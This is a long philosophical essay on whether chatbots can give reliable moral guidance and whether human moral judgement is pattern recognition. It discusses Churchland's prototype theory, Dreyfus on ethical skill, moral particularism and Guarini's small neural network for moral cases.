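# Whether machines can give reliable moral guidance, and whether moral judgement is pattern recognition

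## The two claims and how they are connected

Moral guidance is advice about what a person ought to do. For most of history it came from other people or their writings. A good deal of it now comes from chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Someone who has told a relative to stop visiting unannounced might type, "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" and within seconds get a fluent, perhaps kind and sensible answer. The question is a sample prompt from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the personal questions people ask language models, the large text-trained programs behind chatbots.

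One objection to relying on a machine's answer to a moral question rests on two claims. The unacceptability claim is that moral guidance from a machine is unacceptable, however good it looks. The pattern claim is that human moral judgement is pattern recognition in a space of very many dimensions, which simple computer chips cannot reproduce. Together they seem to form a single argument that people judge by a kind of recognition too rich for a machine, so nobody should take a machine's advice about right and wrong. Whether they do depends on what "guidance", "unacceptable" and "is pattern recognition" mean, and all three are less precise than they seem.

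### Guidelines, considerations and verdicts

The person with the unannounced relative could get three kinds of answer. One is a general guideline, something like "adults may decide who enters their home, and should say so politely". Another is a set of considerations that bear on this case, such as how lonely the relative is, whether the request came without warning, and what the two had agreed before. The third is a verdict, such as "no, you are not being unreasonable".

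Guidelines, considerations and verdicts leave the asker with different amounts of work. She has to decide whether a guideline covers her case, and what to do when two guidelines conflict. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, a paper on using AI to improve moral judgement in hospitals, gives the example of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties, including fidelity, justice and gratitude, and allowed any of them to give way to another. Someone who has the list still does not know which duty should take priority in a particular case. The asker also has to weigh considerations herself, but she need only follow or ignore a verdict.

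Most people who bring such questions to a chatbot seem to want the question settled. Cheng and colleagues distinguish users who want a judgement from users who want the relevant perspectives so they can judge for themselves. They applied this distinction to two public collections of real conversations. A language model did the labelling, choosing among nine labels, and two human annotators agreed with it a little over 70% of the time. When people asked how to understand themselves or others, or whether something was right, more than 90% of the prompts were requests for a finished interpretation or judgement. When they asked what to do, the figure was about 45%. In a further set of chat histories donated by 52 people, the odds that a personal question was a request for a ready-made answer rose by about 40% a year. All 52 already used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may not hold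 for other people. The figures also count only what people ask for, and a model can respond to a request for a verdict with a list of considerations.

The difference matters because objections to machine guidance apply more strongly to some kinds than to others. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) objects that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person. That objection applies far more to a machine that settles the dilemma than to one that lists things to consider.

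### Reliable and acceptable

A reliable moral adviser would be accurate by some standard, stable when irrelevant details change, and open about disagreement where people disagree. Accuracy is the difficult requirement. Doctors can use a biopsy to check a program that reads scans, but no comparable test exists for the boundary question, which belongs to a class that Cheng and colleagues describe as having "no universally agreed-upon ground truth". Anyone who wants to score a machine's moral answers therefore has to choose a substitute for agreed correct answers.

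Popular opinion is the easiest standard to collect, but it is fallible. The philosopher Don Howard, replying to readers of his Big Questions Online essay *Can Machines Become Moral?*, points out that most people once wrongly thought slavery natural and justified. A machine scored against majority opinion at the time would have been marked correct for endorsing slavery.

Researchers can instead compare a machine's advice with that of a respected human adviser. In 2023 Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the "Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that participants, who did not know which advice was whose, preferred ChatGPT's 59.6% of the time. Appiah attributed this to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found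 a "cultural average". He may well be right, but the experiment did not test his explanation, because it measured only which advice people liked.

The most ambitious substitute for known correct answers is what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* uses this standard. One attraction is that nearly everyone already accepts that ignorance, confusion and bias make moral judgements worse, so the standard corrects people's judgements on grounds they already accept. The paper's example is Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, who held that Americans who knew more about the death penalty would find it unacceptable. Researchers can test such a prediction, and the paper cites a 1976 study that supported it. But nobody can give a person every relevant fact and remove every bias, so most of the answers this standard supplies are themselves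 predictions. The paper also concedes that a network trained only to predict people's verdicts cannot explain why people judge an act wrong, much less why it is wrong.

Moral accuracy still has a clear meaning in some cases. Killing out of hatred is morally different from killing in self-defence, and whether the victim is bald makes no moral difference. A machine that got either of these wrong would be inaccurate by any reasonable standard. It is harder to say what counts as accurate in the cases people actually ask about.

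Stability is easier to test because it requires no answer key, only pairs of cases and a view about whether the difference between them matters. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The match between the models' ratings and people's ratings fell significantly, by an amount that varied between models. Such a gap can appear because a model's rating changes when nothing morally important has changed, or because it stays the same when something morally important has. Either way, a good score on familiar wordings is weak evidence of how well a model will do on new ones.

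*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes a Penn State study that gave leading language models a scarce-organ dilemma and compared their choices with those of people in earlier studies. The models gave weight to different patient attributes than people did, and they showed little of the indecision that people express. Their lack of indecision is a failing even if every choice was defensible, because a person who gets a confident answer to a contested question is misinformed about how much people disagree about it.

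Even if a future machine passed every one of these tests, one could still hold that people should not rely on it. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, took this position about the work of judges and psychiatrists. *Judging Computation* quotes him as granting that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get them right: "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks." *The Limits of Computation* connects this view to his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he attacked an increasingly mechanistic picture of human beings. Klenk (2019) separates the question of reliability, whether machines are any good at morality, from the question of whether anyone should take ethical advice from anyone in the first place.

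Whether people accept advice from machines is also a separate question from whether they should. *A moral Turing test* reports experiments in which participants read justifications for choices, some written by people and some by language models. Overall, participants did not prefer the human ones, but they agreed less with any justification they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. Penn Today reports that in a later Wharton study, participants who had resisted a chatbot's advice grew more accepting as they saw how good its reasoning was. Neither the prejudice nor the growing acceptance determines whether people should follow a machine's advice.

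### What a neural network does

The pattern claim uses the vocabulary of neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with connections running from one layer to the next. *Rules*, a 2015 essay by the philosopher Paul Churchland, describes a small network that identifies the mood of a face. The network's bottom layer has 4,096 units, each of which registers the brightness at one point of the image. Each of these units sends its signal to 80 units in the middle layer, and every connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal. A middle unit adds up the signals it receives and becomes more or less active. The top layer has five units, one each for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and boredom, which do the same with the signals from the middle layer. The most active of these five gives the network's answer.

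The network learns to recognise smiles without anyone writing a rule for them. During training, a procedure compares the network's output for each sample face with the right answer and adjusts the weights so that the next output is slightly better. There are 327,680 weights between the bottom and middle layers alone.

A "dimension" is one of the numbers needed to describe something. Three numbers, for red, green and blue, fix a colour on a screen, so the colours fill a space of three dimensions. Each of the faces takes 4,096 numbers to fix, so it is a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the arithmetic is the same. Churchland puts the number of light-sensitive cells in the human retina at about 100 million, and he takes other specialised populations of neurons in the brain to be of similar size. This is why the pattern claim is about "very many dimensions".

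### Three things "is pattern recognition" could mean

As a thesis about *mechanism*, the pattern claim is that the brain makes moral judgements by recognising learned patterns. Evidence can support or undermine this claim. Churchland thinks that people understand a new moral situation by matching it to typical situations they have learned, and calls the underlying account of the brain the best hypothesis currently available. May, in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, instead concludes from neuroscience that moral judgement depends on reasoning, particularly inferring what an act will lead to, what the agent intended and which rules apply. The two views may be closer than they seem, since neurons also have to do the inferring, but "recognition" would then have to cover all of these inferences.

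A stronger thesis holds that pattern recognition is *sufficient* for moral judgement, so an agent could do without explicit principles, a grasp of meaning or the ability to give reasons. *Pattern computationalism (pattern-alism) in machine ethics* (2017) comes close to this view for artificial agents, since it plays down the role of meaning in their moral computation and stresses the patterns in data about moral behaviour. The thesis about mechanism does not establish sufficiency, because a person might recognise a betrayal instantly and still need to reason her way to a decision about it. And someone who could spot betrayals unerringly but could not explain what is wrong with them would be an odd adviser.

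The last thesis, about *correctness*, is that a judgement is right because it fits the pattern. This is stronger than the other two theses, and neither of them supports it. A child uses neurons to add seven and five, but the neurons do not make twelve the right answer. People who grew up in slave-owning societies judged in line with the patterns they had been taught, and on this thesis it is hard to say what they got wrong. Churchland does not go this far. He ends his essay by denying that he wants to deduce moral rules from facts about the brain, and he draws a comparison with the study of how scientists think, which does not free scientists from having to test their theories.

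### From patterns to machines

Take the pattern claim as a thesis about sufficiency, and leave out the remark about chips for a moment. It then supplies the opening premise of a short argument:

1. Moral judgement takes nothing more than recognising patterns of a certain kind.
2. A machine can recognise patterns of that kind.
3. So a machine can make moral judgements.

Howard and Muntean, in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, use much the same argument to support artificial morality, which is the opposite of what the objector wanted. They propose building moral agents that learn patterns from data instead of following rules, and they conclude that artificial morality is possible. Howard is blunter in his essay for Big Questions Online. Critics complain that nobody can see inside a trained network or be sure what it will decide. He replies that the same is true of people, because they are neural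 nets too, and learning has shaped their dispositions.

The pattern claim supports the unacceptability claim only if premise 2 is false, that is, only if ordinary computer hardware cannot recognise the patterns. That is a separate engineering claim and needs its own evidence. A critic who lacks that evidence would do better to reject premise 1, the account of human judgement that the objection started from, and argue that judgement requires something pattern recognition leaves out.

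Even if the premise about chips is true, it shows only that machines reach moral answers differently from people, and their answers could still be good. Churchland himself discusses a similar case in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by applying rules at enormous speed, although Churchland insists that grandmasters think in an entirely different way. Morality may be unlike chess, because a chess game has a result that both players accept and a moral question usually doesn't. But then the worry is that nobody can check the answers, and that would be just as true if the program ran on living neurons.

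The unacceptability claim does not need the pattern claim, as Weizenbaum's example suggests, because it can rest on responsibility. If someone follows bad advice and another person suffers for it, somebody should answer for the advice. Howard argues that it makes no sense to talk of holding the machine responsible until people are ready to grant machines something like human status. Until then, the responsibility falls on designers, manufacturers, owners or users, depending on the case. The claim can also rest on what advice does to the person who takes it. Cheng and colleagues point out that people who consult a coin or a tarot deck often learn something from their own reaction to the result, and that a chatbot's specific and confident answer makes this less likely. They did not measure such harms directly, so the worry is plausible but has only indirect support so far.

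Grounds of this kind would still apply if a machine were perfectly accurate, but they are limited in scope. The person with the unannounced relative, for example, might ask only what she should bear in mind, think it over for a day and then decide. She would then have made the judgement herself and could answer for the result. If that is a proper use of a chatbot, the unacceptability claim is too broad, because it covers moral guidance of every kind.

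## Moral judgement as recognition of learned prototypes

The claim that moral judgement is pattern recognition is easiest to assess as a claim about mechanism, because its truth then depends on what happens in the brain. Churchland illustrates such a mechanism with an eight-year-old at lunchtime in an elementary school, who sees Johnny sneak a banana out of the bag next to Michael. Within a second she is telling Johnny off in front of the class. On Churchland's view, she saw a theft in much the way that she might see a smile, without looking up a rule against stealing and applying it.

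### From a scene to a response

Light from the scene makes each cell in the child's retina more or less active, and the whole pattern of activity represents the scene. Other populations of neurons represent sounds or facial expressions in the same way. Each pattern is a point in an activation space with one dimension per neuron, just as a face in Churchland's small network is a point in a space of many dimensions.

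The signals next pass through synapses, the brain's counterpart of the network's weighted connections, and form a new pattern in the next population of neurons. Most of the information is lost in the process. In the banana case, the synapses presumably discard the colour of Johnny's shirt but keep the stealth of his hand, because experience has tuned them to stealth. Churchland thinks the brain isolates information about a person's mood after four or five layers of synapses, within a few tenths of a second.

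Training has arranged the later spaces so that patterns from similar situations fall close together. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, the typical case of a lie, say, or a theft. Churchland conjectures that the moral space separates morally significant acts from the rest, and bad acts from praiseworthy ones, with smaller regions for lying, cheating, betraying and stealing inside the bad region. The child understands what Johnny is doing when her pattern of activity lands near the prototype of theft.

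The prototype adds what she has learned from earlier thefts to what she saw, so she assumes the banana is Michael's and expects a noisy row if nobody steps in. Further trained connections turn this interpretation into activity in the neurons that drive her muscles. She could also have grabbed the banana and given it back, or told the teacher. Her choice depends on how big and mean Johnny is and how fair the teacher tends to be, and Churchland thinks the same kind of network produces that choice too.

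He also estimates how many categories a brain could hold. His face-reading network uses 327,680 connections to tell five moods apart. At the same ratio, a brain with 100 trillion connections would have room for about 1.5 billion categories. He treats this as an upper limit, and it is very rough, since recognising betrayal may well take more connections than recognising boredom on a face.

Theft is harder to see than a smile because ownership isn't visible. Churchland himself points out that Michael may have stolen the banana earlier, in front of everyone except this one child, and that Johnny may be taking back his own. The same light would reach her eye either way. Only knowledge of the earlier events distinguishes the two cases, and the face network has no memory, because activity in it runs only from bottom to top. Brains also have recurrent connections, which run from later layers back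 to earlier ones, and Churchland relies on these to bring in what a person already knows. With them, his account could cover the banana case, but he does not show a network that does this.

### A worked example

A man tells his sister that her first novel is wonderful, although he found it dull. Suppose his brain placed such remarks in a space with only three axes, for deceit, harm and benefit to the hearer, each running from 0 to 1. The prototype of a lie is at (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) and the prototype of tactful kindness is at (0.6, 0.1, 0.9). All the numbers in this example are invented. In a real brain, an axis would be the activity of one neuron, which need not correspond to a clear concept like "harm".

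The remark starts at (0.8, 0.2, 0.7), which makes it deceitful, fairly harmless and pleasant to hear. Its distance from a prototype is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each axis. This is √(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = √0.62, or about 0.79, for the lie, and √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.09, or 0.30, for tactful kindness. The remark is closer to tactful kindness, so the man sees himself as kind.

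Then a friend mentions that the sister plans to resign from her job because of his praise. She will rely on the remark and be hurt by it. The remark is as deceitful as before, but its harm rises to 0.6 and its benefit falls to 0.3.

| The remark | Position | Distance from "lie" | Distance from "tactful kindness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he first sees it | (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Halfway through the change | (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.54 |
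| Once he knows her plans | (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.24 | 0.81 |

The friend drew attention to a fact, the point moved, and the man now sees that he has told a lie. She did not cite a rule about honesty or deduce anything from one. Churchland thinks moral argument works roughly this way. He would call the halfway position moral ambiguity, where a case activates two prototypes that require incompatible responses.

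The example can also show a deeper kind of disagreement. A woman whose strict upbringing has made her far more sensitive to deceit might give differences on that axis five times as much weight. For her, the original remark lies 0.93 from the lie and 1.02 from tactful kindness. She therefore calls it a lie while the man calls it kindness, even though they agree on every fact. More facts may not resolve the disagreement, because their spaces have different shapes.

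Distances alone cannot show whether an argument was good. If the friend had invented the story about resigning, the point would have moved just as far. Churchland does want the winning category to be the one that fits the facts better. But whether the sister plans to resign is a fact about her, and the man's brain could be in the same state either way.

### Learning, conflict and progress

On this account, moral learning is the slow adjustment of synapses in response to mistakes. It starts with easy distinctions, such as the one between happiness and sadness, which an infant can make before its first birthday. A schoolchild can read subtler moods in other children, and most adults can read them in almost anyone. Churchland counts the virtues as skills of this kind, so he is scornful of sudden moral conversion. Although a person can adopt a rule in an afternoon, these skills take decades to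 develop. A child who learns well but grows up among bad examples may acquire a sharp set of prototypes that serve her only in that setting.

People with the same training can still disagree because they notice different things or have different information. Churchland's main example is abortion. Each side starts from a rule, one about an innocent person's right to live and the other about a woman's right to control her own body. He thinks they really disagree about whether the early fetus is a person, which the rules don't settle. One side compares the fetus to an acorn, which is not yet an oak, and the other compares it to a newborn baby. Each is trying to show that the fetus resembles a prototype whose moral status nobody disputes.

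That is a fair description of much moral argument, but the exchange that Churchland imagines contains more than comparisons. One speaker rejects the idea of an immaterial soul because nobody has verified it, an objection about evidence. The opponent asks why it should be acceptable to end the life of a fetus but not that of a newborn, when the two do not differ fundamentally. This demand for consistency relies on something very like a principle, that cases alike in every important way deserve the same verdict. Churchland could reply that people learn to be troubled by inconsistency in the same way they learn everything else, but then "moving a point" would cover reasoning as well as seeing a resemblance.

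Moral progress happens when prototypes improve over generations. Churchland compares it to progress in science, because courts and legislatures, like research institutions, outlive their members and accumulate experience. Occasionally a thinker unifies scattered cases, as Hobbes did by presenting many separate obligations as parts of one social contract. The philosopher Owen Flanagan doubts that there has been much progress and sees mostly directionless drift as circumstances change. Churchland replies that science and morality use the same learning machinery, so progress should be no less likely in morality than in science. But moral feedback is less reliable, because an unjust practice can look like a success to the people who run the courts, whereas a failed experiment is usually plain to everyone in the laboratory.

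### The evidence against rules

Churchland also argues directly that rules do not produce moral behaviour. A rule in the literal sense is a sentence, so it needs a language, but other social animals keep order among themselves without one. He describes adult chimpanzees that scold a juvenile for stealing an infant's food and hand the food back, wolves that comfort an injured companion, and lions that share a kill among all who hunted. He cites no research for these descriptions, and his reference list contains only a philosophy textbook and a paper on the chess computer Deep Blue. The descriptions may well be accurate, but an adult chimpanzee might return the food to protect a relative or keep an ally. And if animals do have a moral order without rules, humans could have inherited it and added rules to it.

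Churchland's human example is a relative, Aunt Betty, whose stroke caused global aphasia, an almost complete loss of the ability to produce or understand language. She could still drive, shop and cook. When the family visited, she followed the children's quarrels, comforted whoever was crying and shared out the pastries fairly. He concludes that her moral understanding worked much as before, without any rules to follow.

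This is an anecdote about one person whom nobody tested, and sharing pastries is a very familiar moral problem. Aunt Betty had also spent her whole life before the stroke hearing people praise, forbid and explain, so language may have shaped the synapses she still used after she lost it.

Controlled studies make parts of the story plausible. CARTA's *Language and thought are not the same thing*, a summary from a research centre on human origins, describes people with global aphasia who can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and think about what another person is thinking. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* examined two people with global aphasia, neither of whom could name any pictures aloud, and concluded that the brain's language network is not needed to understand pictured events. Someone who can tell who is doing what to whom has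 at least the basic understanding needed to recognise a theft.

Other findings are less encouraging. *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia*, from the Boston University Center for Brain Recovery, covers 44 people, most with mild aphasia, who did two nonverbal tasks that required working out what someone else believed. Of these, 22% were impaired on one task and 36% on the other. The severity of their language loss did not predict who did badly, which suggests that the stroke or poor vascular health, rather than the loss of language, caused the impairment. Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, report similar difficulties in a progressive form of aphasia.

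The studies may conflict partly because they tested different kinds of patients. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* points out that many of the "severe" cases in other studies had lost grammar but could still match words to pictures. Its own patients who could not produce meaningful language at all reasoned worse. The criticism applies to the two people in the study of pictured events, who were both good at matching words to pictures. None of these studies measured moral judgement, so they are only indirect evidence about Aunt Betty.

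A further experiment raises a more basic problem for Churchland. MIT's *Separating logic and language* reports that Evelina Fedorenko's group and the neuroscientist Rosemary Varley gave number puzzles to two people with severe aphasia. Each puzzle showed two lists, and the participant had to find the rule that turned one into the other, such as reversing the digits, and then apply it to new lists. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* adds that the comparison group was 40 adults without brain injuries. According to the McGovern Institute, the researchers see strong support for a separation between logic and language in the brain. If they are right, a person can lose language and still find and follow rules, so Aunt Betty's aphasia does not show that she had no rules.

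Adams goes further in *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (2020) and takes such patients as evidence for an inner language of thought, a system of mental symbols distinct from any spoken language. Moral rules could be stored there too, although the evidence from aphasia does not show that they are. Churchland can reply that he meant only rules in words, but then his argument rules out a much narrower view, that people consult remembered sentences before they act.

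Neither the commentary published alongside Churchland's essay nor Churchland's reply to it tests the account of prototypes. In the commentary, *Applied Metascience of Neuroethics*, Hannes Boelsen notes in passing that Churchland's whole case assumes literal rules require a language. He does not challenge the assumption, and gives the essay his "full support". Most of his commentary is about sorting the essay into one of fifteen topics in neuroethics. He searched its title and abstract for keywords, which placed it under "Moral Theory". In his reply, *A Skeptical Note on Bibliometrics*, Churchland (2015) agrees that such sorting helps scholars find relevant papers but doubts that it adds any understanding of the topics.

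The remaining evidence concerns what people can put into words. Lynn Westmoreland, a congressman from Georgia, defended displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse on the comedy programme *The Colbert Report*. When the host asked him to name them, he could name only three. Churchland still presumes he is a decent man, partly because voters trusted him enough to elect him, but winning an election is weak evidence of good character. Westmoreland might also have recognised all ten immediately if he had heard them.

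*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, describes a study that compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. All three groups still knew the moral norms, but those with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with rapid, emotionally driven moral judgements. Knowing the norms was evidently not enough to make those judgements. A failure to match prototypes could explain the difficulty, but so could a lack of emotion.

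### Moral skill

Churchland's argument from skill is stronger. An experienced basketball player can tell a beginner to dribble up the court and pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring. Churchland points out that the beginner could always have this advice in front of him and still be hopeless, because he wouldn't know how to spot that chance. Ten thousand more rules wouldn't help, because he could never find the right one in time. This is convincing for split-second decisions, and many moral decisions are made that quickly. It is much less convincing when someone spends a week deciding whether to report a colleague.

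Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1991), in *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise*, had already described how moral skill might develop. They describe five stages of learning, with driving as one example. A novice changes gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner listens for an engine that is racing or straining. A competent driver who leaves the motorway too fast works out what to do and is relieved to get round the bend. A proficient driver senses straight away that he is going too fast, but still has to choose between easing off and braking. An expert takes his foot off the accelerator without deliberating. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restate the model and include a sixth stage, mastery, for highly motivated learners.

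To show how little an expert needs to calculate, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had the chess player Julio Kaplan add numbers, given as beeps about once a second, while he played at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result is striking, but it comes from one player in a game he had studied for years.

They apply the stages to ethics on the explicit condition that ethical conduct is a form of expertise. For example, a child learns never to lie. When a killer asks where her friend is hiding, she tells the truth, and the friend dies. She regrets this and adopts a more careful maxim, not to lie unless the truth could get someone seriously hurt. That maxim eventually fails her too. After enough experience, she tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting a maxim.

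The brothers leave more room for deliberation than this account suggests. An expert may feel torn when a situation lies near the boundary between two familiar types, which is close to Churchland's idea of ambiguity. She then looks for more information until one response seems clearly right. Even when she feels sure, she may go back over how she came to see the case as she does and look at what she ignored the first time. She may also talk to people who disagree, each telling the story in a way that makes their own response seem natural, though they need not end up agreeing.

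People return to principles only when a case is so unfamiliar that nobody has a trained response to it, such as deciding who stays in an overcrowded lifeboat. The brothers expect crude decisions in such cases, because experience has not refined the principles. This matters for moral guidance because people often ask for advice when they can no longer rely on their own sense of a situation. Some are torn between two familiar readings and need more facts or another way of seeing the case. Others face something quite new to them, and a general principle, even a crude one, may be the best help available.

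A driver who misjudges a bend skids off the road, but ethical failure has no such obvious sign. For Dreyfus and Dreyfus, ethical expertise means "doing what those who already are accepted as ethical experts do and approve". They admit that this is circular but deny that it is viciously so. The circularity is still a serious difficulty, because a pupil who learned perfectly from the accepted experts of a slave-owning society would have approved of slavery. Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, similarly object that Hubert Dreyfus's general account of experts gives no indication that they could endanger society. The brothers accept that people may question whether their community's practices are just, but say that such criticism needs a separate source of justification, which their model of skill was never meant to provide.

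## Whether the learned pattern contains moral principles

Churchland and the Dreyfus brothers think that morally skilled people rarely consult principles. Even if that is true, a principle might still describe what those people have learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a comparison with grammar, which has rules even though a fluent speaker can simply see that a sentence is wrong. Likewise, the child who sees at once that Johnny is stealing may have learned something that a principle would state correctly, even if nobody has ever told her the principle.

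Whether the learned pattern contains moral principles depends largely on what kind of principle is meant. A total standard settles whether an act is right or wrong. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, then Jill did wrong when she killed Jack, and no further fact can change that. Under a contributory standard, a feature only counts for or against an act. If "killing is wrong" is contributory, the killing counts against what Jill did, but Jack's attack on her may count more strongly in her favour. Ross's seven duties are contributory standards, whereas the utilitarian principle that one should always produce the most happiness is a total standard.

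### Whether a moral outlook can be written down

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules could capture what a good person knows. A kind person, for example, notices when an act will upset someone, but sometimes the upset should not decide the matter, because somebody else has a right at stake. To be reliably kind, she has to notice rights as well as feelings and see which matters more in each case. McDowell thinks that however carefully she wrote down her view of how to live, a case would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because her view never fitted a formula.

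McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule they could in principle state. He replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil does so up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and cannot see that anything has changed. His answers up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 as far as 1000 and 4 after that". Any finite run of answers fits more than one rule, so it cannot show which rule he grasped. People are still confident that an ordinary pupil will write 1002. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that appealing to a hidden mental mechanism would give no further grounds for it. If arithmetic depends on this shared sense, depending on it openly does not make moral judgement less rational.

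Moral teaching looks similar. Adults show a child what to do in a few cases, with some explanation of why, and she then handles new ones. McDowell admits that this is remarkable, but supposing that she has guessed a universal formula from those few cases makes it no easier to understand.

The argument shows that consistent judgement does not prove there is a rule, but it does not show that there is no rule. McDowell supports the stronger conclusion mostly by claiming that exceptions always turn up. Exceptions refute a total standard but not a contributory one, which does not determine a verdict on its own. The argument from arithmetic is also very general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, if rules fall short wherever people reason or apply concepts, then moral principles are no worse off than the laws of logic, and a follower of Kant could accept that.

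McDowell has another reason to distrust the idea of weighing. He says that when a situation calls for courage, the danger is no reason at all for a courageous person to run away. It is "silenced" rather than outweighed by a better reason. If he is right, some good judgements do not come from weighing considerations for and against, even where weighing them would have given the same answer.

### Reasons that change with the case

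Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and rejects contributory standards as well. He is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on moral principles. He thinks moral questions have right answers, so he is not a relativist, but he holds that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, retells one of Dancy's examples, about a borrowed book. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but it stops being a reason if you learn that the lender had stolen the book.

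Someone who believes in moral principles can answer a counterexample by adding an exception, as in "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it." Reasons can vary with context in a regular way. As an example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a reading of Kant in which the happiness an act would bring someone counts in its favour only if that happiness is consistent with the moral law.

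The other possible answer is that the reason remains but is outweighed. In *Problems for hard moral particularism*, Cecchini (2020) imagines that you have promised to pick up a friend and then discover that he is planning a terrorist attack on a shopping mall. A particularist says that the promise no longer gives you any reason to pick him up. A follower of Ross says that it still does, but that the lives at stake easily outweigh it. Both would tell you not to pick him up, so we can't tell from the verdict who is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a particularist holds that the details of a case make an act right or wrong, even when a principle points to the same verdict.

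In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe how our moral verdicts change as we learn more facts. We think an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we hear that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when we hear that many more people died as a result. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) sets out the argument that the three philosophers build on this ability. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to cases they have never met. According to the argument, finite creatures could not do this unless wrong acts had something in common for them to pick up.

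Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that the common element in wrong acts could be a long either-or property. A short example is the property of having an opponent or a ball. Chess has an opponent but no ball, tennis has both, and a child's game of bouncing a ball against a wall has a ball but no opponent. Neither feature is common to all three games, but each game has at least one of them.

Tsu is not persuaded, and cites Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern humans can learn would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game", let alone for "wrong". The three philosophers could reply that people learn patterns they cannot put into words, but Tsu says they would then have to explain how. The problem may also extend beyond morality. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen traces the apparent lack of a common element in evaluative terms to general causes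 that are not specific to evaluation.

Dancy himself replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He denied that accepting similarities between learned examples requires believing in principles, and he suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right and wrong without principles.

The suggestion helps both sides. A trained network is an example of what Tsu asked for, a system that has picked up a pattern nobody has stated. The acts it classifies as wrong must also have something in common, though only in the trivial sense that they all produce the output "wrong". Neither side would count that as a principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they generally agree that a vast formula linking every possible set of facts to a verdict is not one, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The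 dispute depends on whether the network's weights also contain something shorter and more informative.

### The Moral Case Classifier

In 2013 the philosopher Marcello Guarini looked for moral principles inside a small network that he calls the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. The case may also include motives and consequences, such as revenge, self-defence or the suffering of many innocent people. There are two possible acts, six motives and eight consequences. Each name or phrase has its own pattern of numbers, which goes into the network's eight input units.

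The network takes in a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", and so on. The input units send signals to a middle layer of 24 hidden units. After each phrase, the network copies the activity of the hidden units into 24 context units, which feed it back to the hidden units when the next phrase arrives. This gives the network a short memory, which Churchland's face network lacked. A single output unit gives the verdict, and training pushes its value towards 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

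If every context unit connects to every hidden unit, training has to set 792 weights: 192 from input to hidden units (8 × 24), 576 from context to hidden units (24 × 24), and 24 from hidden units to the output. This count excludes bias terms, the adjustable constants that many networks add to each unit. Churchland's face network had more than 400 times as many weights.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He found that it learned much better when he gave it a target verdict at each stage of a case instead of only at the end. Some networks that could not learn the cases from a single final verdict learned them this way.

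Some of the cases resemble a 1971 thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected your kidneys to a great violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself within the next nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and she compares this with ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. A common objection is that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to draw this distinction, so that allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden was permissible but killing someone for the same purpose was not. He takes no side on whether the distinction is right. He wanted to know how two cases could get opposite verdicts and still count as similar.

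### How near one case is to another

At the end of each case, the 24 hidden units hold 24 numbers, so the case is a point in a 24-dimensional activation space. Nobody labelled which cases resemble each other, so the arrangement of the points is a by-product of learning the verdicts.

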